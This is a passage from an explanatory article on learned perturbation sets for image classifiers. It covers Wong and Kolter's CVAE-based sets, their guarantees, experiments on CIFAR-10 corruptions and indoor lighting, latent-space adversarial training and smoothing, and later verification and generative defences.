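$$\text{there is an } x'\in\mathcal S(x)\ \text{ with }\ d(x',\tilde x)\le\tau,$$

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. To measure this, they search the latent ball with PGD for the output closest to x̃. A classifier that resists everything in the set will then also have faced something very close to the real change.

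A set that contained every possible image would pass this test perfectly. The *sufficient likelihood* test therefore asks whether typical members of the set are realistic. It draws z from the prior, cut off at radius ε, and requires real changed images to be probable on average:

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim p_\varepsilon}\big[p_\theta(\tilde x)\big]\ \ge\ \lambda,\qquad \theta=g(z,x)$$

In practice they draw five random members of the set and average their squared distance from x̃. A low average suggests that random samples would make useful extra training data.

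### What a well-trained CVAE guarantees

Theorem 1 connects the training objective to the necessary subset test. Suppose that latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution give an expected squared error of at most D, and that KL ≤ ½ΣKᵢ, where ½Kᵢ limits the divergence in dimension i. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the latent space. Then some latent vector satisfies both

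$$\|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|_2^2\le\frac{D}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left\|\frac{z-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\|_2\le Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},$$

where B depends on the Kᵢ. The proof takes three steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius r around the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. It holds a share 1 − α of the probability. If every point in it had an error above D/(1 − α), the overall average would exceed D, so at least one point has an error no larger than that.
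2. Compare the encoder with the prior. In one dimension the KL divergence is ½(ρ − 1 − ln ρ + t²), where ρ is the encoder's variance divided by the prior's and t is the gap between their means in prior standard deviations. Neither ρ − 1 − ln ρ nor t² can be negative, so t² ≤ K and ρ − ln ρ ≤ 1 + K. The second inequality puts a ceiling on ρ, and B is the square root of the highest ceiling in any dimension.
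3. Measure the point from step 1 in the prior's units. Its distance from the encoder's mean grows from r to at most Br, and the gap between the two means adds at most √ΣKᵢ.

One example has two latent dimensions, an expected squared error of 0.01, α = 0.5 and K = 0.1 in each dimension. Half of the probability mass of a two-dimensional standard normal lies within r = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. Solving ρ − ln ρ = 1.1 gives a maximum ρ of about 1.52, so B, its square root, is about 1.23. By the theorem, some point within a radius of 1.23 × 1.18 + √0.2, or about 1.90, has a squared error of at most 0.02. With K = 0, the encoder and the prior coincide and the radius shrinks to 1.18.

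As D and the Kᵢ approach zero, the error bound approaches zero and the radius approaches r. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may not reach these limits. An autoencoder can't reach them when the perturbation set is varied, because an encoder that always matched the prior would give the decoder no information about which change to reproduce.

Theorem 2 bounds the error of the average member of the set instead of the best one. For latent vectors drawn from the prior, truncated at radius r, the expected squared error is at most H·D/(1 − α). The extra factor H is needed because training controls the error only where the encoder's distribution has probability mass, but the vectors are drawn from the prior. Where the prior is much denser than the encoder's distribution, a large error would have little effect on training but contribute heavily to the average.

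The mismatch grows exponentially with distance. If the two distributions are one-dimensional and equally wide, with means one standard deviation apart, then at three standard deviations from the prior's mean, on the side away from the encoder's, the prior is 33 times as dense as the encoder's distribution. At six, it is 665 times as dense. Without a cut-off, the ratio would have no limit. H is the product of one such factor for each latent dimension, so with hundreds of dimensions the bound is far too loose to be numerically useful. Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the theorems desirable, since a set whose average member closely matched one particular foggy image would contain little variety.

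### Choosing the radius

The radius comes from data that played no part in training. For each validation pair, Wong and Kolter measure how far the encoder's mean lies from the prior's, and they take the largest distance:

$$\varepsilon=\max_i\left\|\frac{\mu(\tilde x_i,x_i)-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}\right\|_2$$

Locus Lab demonstrates this with one photograph of a frog and 12 corrupted versions of it. The largest distance is 10.6, which they round up to a radius of 11. Within that radius, the best matches have a mean squared error below 0.002, while random members of the set average 0.017.

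Because the radius is a maximum, the most extreme example determines the size of the whole ball. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the radius was 28, although half of the encoded corruptions lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The rest of the ball may contain blends of known corruptions, or changes that nobody observed. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for defence, they would rather have a set that is too large than one that leaves out real attacks. The drawback appeared in their lighting experiment, where attacks at the full radius began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects in the room.

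Low average error does not rule out such members. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a spike function, which is zero except between −1/a² and 1/a², where it rises in a straight line to a height of a and falls back. The function's value represents the generator's error at each latent value. The spike has an area of 1/a, so its average under a standard normal distribution is below 1/a. At a = 100, the average error is under 0.01, but the worst error is 100. Random sampling would almost never land on the spike, but an attacker looks for such points.

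They therefore also report the largest distance from x̃ that PGD can find within the set. This number is hard to interpret because a large distance may reflect either legitimate variety, as in a set of rotated digits, or nonsensical images, so someone still has to look at the images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues later used learned sets in formal verification in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). They acknowledge that such a guarantee is only as good as the generative model, and add that when a check fails, the failing image can show whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

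### Three test beds

The MNIST experiment uses changes that have a formula, so the correct perturbation set is known. Each digit is rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed at a random position on a larger canvas.

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter use the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed to test classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The benchmark has 15 types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five severities. Wong and Kolter drop the three noise types, which resemble norm-bounded changes, and keep the other 12 at the highest severity, for 600,000 corrupted training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge that they use them for a different purpose. Even the fog is generated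 by an algorithm, which draws a new cloud for each image. The experiment therefore shows that a CVAE can imitate varied image-processing effects, which is easier than capturing real weather.

The lighting data come from *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues, 2019), which contains real photographs of 1,016 indoor scenes in 95 rooms across 12 buildings. The researchers closed the blinds, switched off the lights and used a motorised flash to light each scene from 25 directions, mostly by bouncing the light off walls and ceilings. The dataset also labels the material of each surface, which a model can be trained to predict. It covers a wide range of rooms and objects but only one kind of light source, so it provides little information about daylight or street lamps.

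The table gives the average squared error per pixel value on test images.

| Test bed | Radius | Best match in the set | Random member | Farthest member found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST transformations | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Indoor lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

In each case the best match is roughly five to eight times closer than a random member. The MNIST errors seem to use rescaled pixel values, so they are not comparable with the other two rows. The evidence is a side experiment in which Wong and Kolter learned an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. The best matches had errors of 0.25 and 0.27, but if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, returning the digit unchanged would give an error of at most 0.09. Random members of that set had an error of 0.32, so searching it barely helped. Independent noise in every pixel has no pattern for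 a generator to learn, and an exact formula is still the better choice where one exists.

For CIFAR-10, these measurements are stronger evidence than Theorem 1. The average KL divergence was 69.3, so the Kᵢ must add up to at least 138.6. With about 500 latent dimensions and α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a good match only if the radius is at least 43, well above the 28 that Wong and Kolter used. The theory makes the low error they measured within 28 plausible but does not guarantee it.

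The method needs few examples per image. On MNIST, a model trained on only one transformed version of each image reached a best-match error of 0.10, compared with 0.11 for a model trained on new transformations throughout. The single-version model learned a looser set, however, with a random-member error of 0.61 and a farthest distance of 1.34. Training on five versions per image reduced these to 0.53 and 0.86. One version per image still amounts to about 59,000 different transformations, so the result does not show that a small collection of pairs is enough.

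Knowing which image is the original also helps. When Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of corrupted CIFAR-10 images alone, the KL divergence rose from 69 to 183 and the encoder's approximation error from 0.005 to 0.019. A PGD search of the latent ball closed most of that gap, with errors of 0.007 for random pairs and 0.006 when the original was known. In the lighting data, no flash direction counts as the unchanged one, so Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs from each scene. With sixteen times as many pixels, the lighting model's best-match error rose only from 0.006 to 0.009.

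In the CIFAR-10 latent space, the types of corruption also lie at different distances from the original image. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. All the corruptions were at top severity, so distance does not simply measure strength. A more likely explanation is that fog or frost takes a different form in each image, so the encoder has to pass on more detail, which moves its output further from the prior. Reducing the radius removes whole types of corruption, but a guarantee for a small radius can still cover other types completely.

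### Learning without pairs

At about the same time, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, developed a method that doesn't need paired images. It takes two separate collections, such as traffic signs in sunshine and other traffic signs in snow, and learns to translate images from one to the other. They mostly use MUNIT, an existing image-translation system that separates an image's content from "nuisance" features such as weather. Varying the nuisance values produces anything from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. There are two of these values for small images and eight for larger ones, each with a fixed range of −1 to 1, whereas Wong and Kolter measure their radius from data.

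Unpaired collections are far easier to gather because nobody has to photograph the same sign twice. But training only requires the translated images, as a group, to resemble the snowy collection. Nothing in the data shows what a particular sign looks like in snow, so there is no x̃ for either of Wong and Kolter's tests. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a learned model reflects real conditions. Their evidence is indirect. They saved a translation model at eight stages of training and found that the later versions produced more robust classifiers.

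Wong and Kolter argued that paired examples allow more targeted and complex perturbation sets, while Robey and colleagues described the paired work as covering simple corruptions and their own as covering harder, natural shifts. The data divide less clearly, because Robey and colleagues also used synthetic corruptions and the paired lighting images are real. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same task. Robey later co-authored Wu and colleagues' paper, which also uses paired sets and adopts Wong and Kolter's CVAE definition.

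## Training and certifying models with learned perturbation sets

Because a learned perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball in latent space, Wong and Kolter could reuse the standard attack and certified defence for such balls. They put the trained generator in front of the classifier and treated the pair as one network whose input is the latent vector.

### Attacking through the generator

For an image x, a generator g and a classifier h, PGD in latent space works as follows:

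1. Start with the standardised latent vector u at zero, the centre of the ball.
2. Generate the changed image g(u, x), classify it with h and compute the loss.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and then through the generator, to find how the loss changes with each value in u.
4. Move u a distance α in the direction of that gradient.
5. If u is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Then repeat from step 2.

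Suppose there are two latent dimensions, a radius of 2 and a step size of 1.5. If the first gradient points along (3, 4), u moves to (0.9, 1.2). If the next points along (4, 3), u moves to (2.1, 2.1). Its length is now 2.97, which exceeds the radius, so the attack shrinks u to (1.41, 1.41).

The attacker controls only u, so every adversarial example is an image the generator can produce. When Locus Lab attacked an ordinary classifier using a photograph of a frog, the attack produced a blurred image of the frog that the classifier labelled a cat.

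Adversarial training uses this attack instead of the pixel version, and the generator stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained at the full radius of 28 with seven steps of 5.6, enough to reach the edge of the ball. This took 28 hours on one graphics card, after 22 hours spent training the CVAE.

### Robustness to image corruptions

The CIFAR-10 tests used three radii, 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoded corruptions. The three corruptions new to every model were Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Wong and Kolter compared their models with AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, and with two published models that other researchers had trained against norm-bounded attacks.

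| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
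| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Adversarial training and training on random samples gave almost the same accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and images with unseen corruptions. Under attack, their accuracy differed by 3.5 points at the smallest radius and 12.2 at the largest. Someone who cares only about ordinary corruptions could therefore train on random samples instead of adversarially.

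Both methods also beat training on the corrupted images themselves, even when tested on clean photographs. This may be because the generator supplies new variations throughout training, while the corrupted dataset has the same 12 versions of each image. Wong and Kolter did not test this explanation. The result on unseen corruptions is encouraging, though Gaussian blur closely resembles the defocus blur in the training data.

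At radius 3.9, the model trained on corrupted images has 37.2% robust accuracy, according to both the paper's table and Locus Lab's walk-through. The paper's text gives 17.8%, which is the figure for radius 10.2. Adversarial training's lead at radius 3.9 is therefore 29 percentage points, not 48.

The two norm-trained models were trained for a different goal and without corrupted images, so Wong and Kolter call their lower scores unsurprising. However, both did better under attack at all three radii than the model trained on corrupted images, although that model did far better on ordinary corruptions. AugMix's scores are probably too low, because its official code gave worse results than the published ones.

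The attack results also depend on the generator, because the attacker used the same one that had supplied the training examples. The adversarially trained model was therefore tested against the kind of attack it had trained on. PGD was the only attack, and gradient masking could have made the models look more robust than they were. The accuracies on corrupted images, including those with unseen corruptions, avoid both problems because the benchmark's own algorithms produced those images.

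### More norms do not always help with corruptions

Maini and colleagues also tested their multi-norm models on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. They used a different network from Wong and Kolter's and included noise among the corruptions. MSD scored 74.2%, AVG 76.8% and MAX 70.8%, all between the ordinary model's 66.0% and the ℓ2 model's 82.7%. Defending against more norms therefore did not give more protection against corruptions than defending against ℓ2 alone. They presented the test as exploratory and saw no principled reason why a defence should work outside its own perturbation set.

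The gap between the ℓ2 and MSD models was already present on clean images, where they scored 90.2% and 81.1%. Corruptions lowered the ℓ2 model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the MSD model's by 6.9. MSD training therefore made the model no more sensitive to corruptions than ℓ2 training did, but it reduced clean accuracy in exchange for robustness that did not help on this test.

### Robustness to lighting

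In the lighting experiment, a network labelled every pixel of an indoor scene with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Wong and Kolter tested on 30 new scenes, at radii containing half, three quarters and all of the encoded lighting changes in their validation data. Accuracy here is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

| Training | Ordinary lighting changes | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
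|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light direction | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all 25 lights | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy at the full radius from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 45.2% to 41.7%. At the smallest radius, robust accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The gain in robustness therefore outweighs the lost accuracy mainly under extreme lighting, where the generator is also least reliable, since some attacks at the full radius hide objects in shadow.

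Training on random samples did worse than training on real photographs in every column, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. With 25 real lighting conditions per scene already available, the generator may have added little useful variety, while its errors still affected training.

### Randomized smoothing in latent space

PGD cannot give a guarantee, so Wong and Kolter also used randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies. They added the noise to the latent vector instead of the pixels:

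1. Draw 100 random latent vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every dimension.
2. Generate a changed image from each vector, classify all the images and find the most common class.
3. Draw another 10,000 vectors and count how often that class wins.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the class's true share of the vote. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong.
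5. If p is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, give no answer.

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 1.22 and p = 0.95, the certified radius is 1.22 × 1.645, or about 2.0. No shift of the latent vector within that radius can change the majority class. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, p is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Wong and Kolter chose three noise levels so that these limits match the radii in the CIFAR-10 tests, and trained a classifier at each level.

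| Noise level σ | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | doubtful | 39.4% | 0% |

The two lower noise levels were about two points more accurate than adversarial training on corrupted images, but more than five points less accurate on unseen corruptions. Where their certified accuracy was zero, the radius was larger than the noise can certify. The model with σ = 3.19 could have certified images at radius 10.2, but its certified accuracy there was also zero because no image received the required unanimous vote.

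The paper gives 86.7% for the doubtful entry, exactly the model's clean accuracy. If that figure were right, the correct class would have received at least 80% of the vote on every correctly classified image, but less than the 89% needed for radius 3.9 on more than half of them. A copying error is more likely, and it casts some doubt on the 39.4% in the next column.

Wong and Kolter suggest that the highest noise level failed at radius 10.2 because the random vectors were about 23 long, close to the edge of the learned set. The vectors were probably much longer, since normal noise in k dimensions has a typical length of σ√k, which is about 71 for σ = 3.19 and 500 dimensions. A length of 23 would fit a noise level of about 1. At a length of 71, most votes would have come from images far outside the set's radius of 28, where nobody had checked the generator's output.

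More noise makes this worse. The typical noise vector is about seven times as long as the largest radius that smoothing can certify, whatever the value of σ. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 perturbation set would require noise vectors with a length of about 200. Smoothing in pixel space also uses long noise vectors, but a noisy photograph is well defined at any noise level, while a generator may produce nonsense when its input is far from what it saw in training.

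For lighting, Wong and Kolter used noise with σ = 6.90. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes, and 12.4% of pixels had a certified correct label at radius 7.35. With 256 latent dimensions, the noise vectors were typically about 110 long, while the perturbation set's radius was 17. This mismatch may partly explain why the smoothed model's accuracy fell below the 41.7% that adversarial training achieved.

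### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a learned set covers only images the generator can produce, and a real foggy photograph is usually close to one of those images but not identical to it. On CIFAR-10, the best match had an average squared error of 0.005 per value. If values run from 0 to 1, that is a Euclidean distance of √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9, nearly eight times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The difference may be harmless fine detail, but the certificate does not rule out a mistake on the real photograph.

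Smoothing in latent space has a further gap that does not arise in pixel space. With pixels, adding noise to an already altered image x + δ gives exactly the noisy images that the certificate covers. The latent certificate covers images of the form g(u + noise, x), which require the original image x, but a deployed classifier receives only the foggy image x′. The published prediction procedure would feed x′ to the generator and vote over g(noise, x′). This adds fog to an already foggy image, and the certificate does not cover the resulting vote.

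A certificate establishes, with high probability, that the vote for a known original stays the same across a measured part of the learned set. This can still be useful for particular corruptions. A radius of 3.9 contains most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, so certification at that radius covers most of the generator's versions of them.

### Verifying the classifier and generator together

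Wu and colleagues avoided the voting problem by proving a property of the ordinary classifier. They joined the classifier to a CVAE generator and checked whether any latent vector within radius δ leads to a wrong answer. If none does, the classifier is right on every image generated from those vectors, and this guarantee has no sampling error.

The difficulty lies in the generator's last layer, which uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, to produce each pixel value. Most exact verification tools handle only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues therefore used a loop of approximation and correction:

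1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. The enclosed region contains every true output and some impossible ones.
2. Search for a wrong answer within this looser description, using a verification program called Marabou. If there is none, the real network is also safe.
3. If the search finds a wrong answer, check it against the true sigmoids. If it holds up, it is a real failure.
4. If it relies on impossible values, add bounds with one bend each to exclude it, and search again.

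A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids, so correcting only where a false alarm occurs keeps the problem small. The gain was modest. In one test with sheared MNIST digits, the average provable radius rose from 0.139 to 0.157, while the average running time rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

The group then trained a separate generator for each of ten changes and tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified images per change. The table shows how many of those images the group could certify within 20 minutes each.

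| Dataset | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
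| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes in shape were much harder to certify than changes in brightness or contrast. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the program may have run out of time.

These radii are small. They are measured in standard deviations of the prior, and even with a single latent dimension, only 8% of the prior's probability lies within 0.1 of the centre and 38% within 0.5. The ball is centred on the average change that the prior network predicts, not on the unchanged image. A proof for fog at δ = 0.1 therefore covers slight variations on a typical fog, but little of the range from clear air to thick fog.

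Wu and colleagues compared four classifiers for shear on MNIST, using 500 correctly classified images for each, and training on generated shears gave the best certified results. The classifier trained this way, with the method of Robey, Hassani and Pappas, was certified on 86.6% of images at δ = 0.1, compared with 73.8% for norm-bounded adversarial training and 62.4% for ordinary training. Invariant risk minimization, which is meant to learn features that predict equally well across several environments, reached only 37.0%. Its accuracy on generated shears (78.7%) was almost the same as that of norm-bounded training (79.5%), so testing on samples from the set would not have revealed the difference in certification between the two.

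The quality of the generator still limits these proofs. Wu and colleagues reply that the image behind a failed proof can show where the generator needs more training data. They want people to check both the generated changes and the failures, much as industrial verification teams keep revising their specifications. But if the generator never produces thick fog, the proof may succeed, and there will be no failed example to reveal the omission.

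Scale also limits these proofs, whose classifiers were smaller than a standard ResNet. Marabou's developers later turned the shear problem into a public benchmark, which *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes. The benchmark still uses MNIST digits, so it tests verification tools on learned sets but does not show that they can handle realistic photographs.

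### Generative models in recent defences

Recent defences also use generative models, though often for purposes other than defining a perturbation set. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies robustness to ℓ2 changes to pixels. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, cleans each noisy copy of an image before the classifier labels it for the majority vote. The model's noise estimates contain errors, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors set new records for certified ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A poor diffusion model reduces the number of certificates, but each one still covers a precisely defined ℓ2 ball, whereas a poor generator for a learned perturbation set changes which perturbations a certificate covers.

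*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) is closer to Wong and Kolter's latent smoothing. It generates new views of a radar image and takes a majority vote over them. This improved accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks. With the same number of votes, the method consistently beat randomized smoothing with pixel noise, but it needed more computation. These are measurements against particular attacks, so they do not give the guarantee that latent smoothing was meant to provide.

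Another approach learns how likely each perturbation is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) estimates how often a classifier would fail when the true distribution of perturbations is unknown. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the learned distribution put more of its probability towards the edges, where the classifier's decisions are more likely to change. This makes the estimate deliberately cautious. Because the estimate is a failure rate, a model can score well and still fail on rare perturbations that an attacker could seek out.
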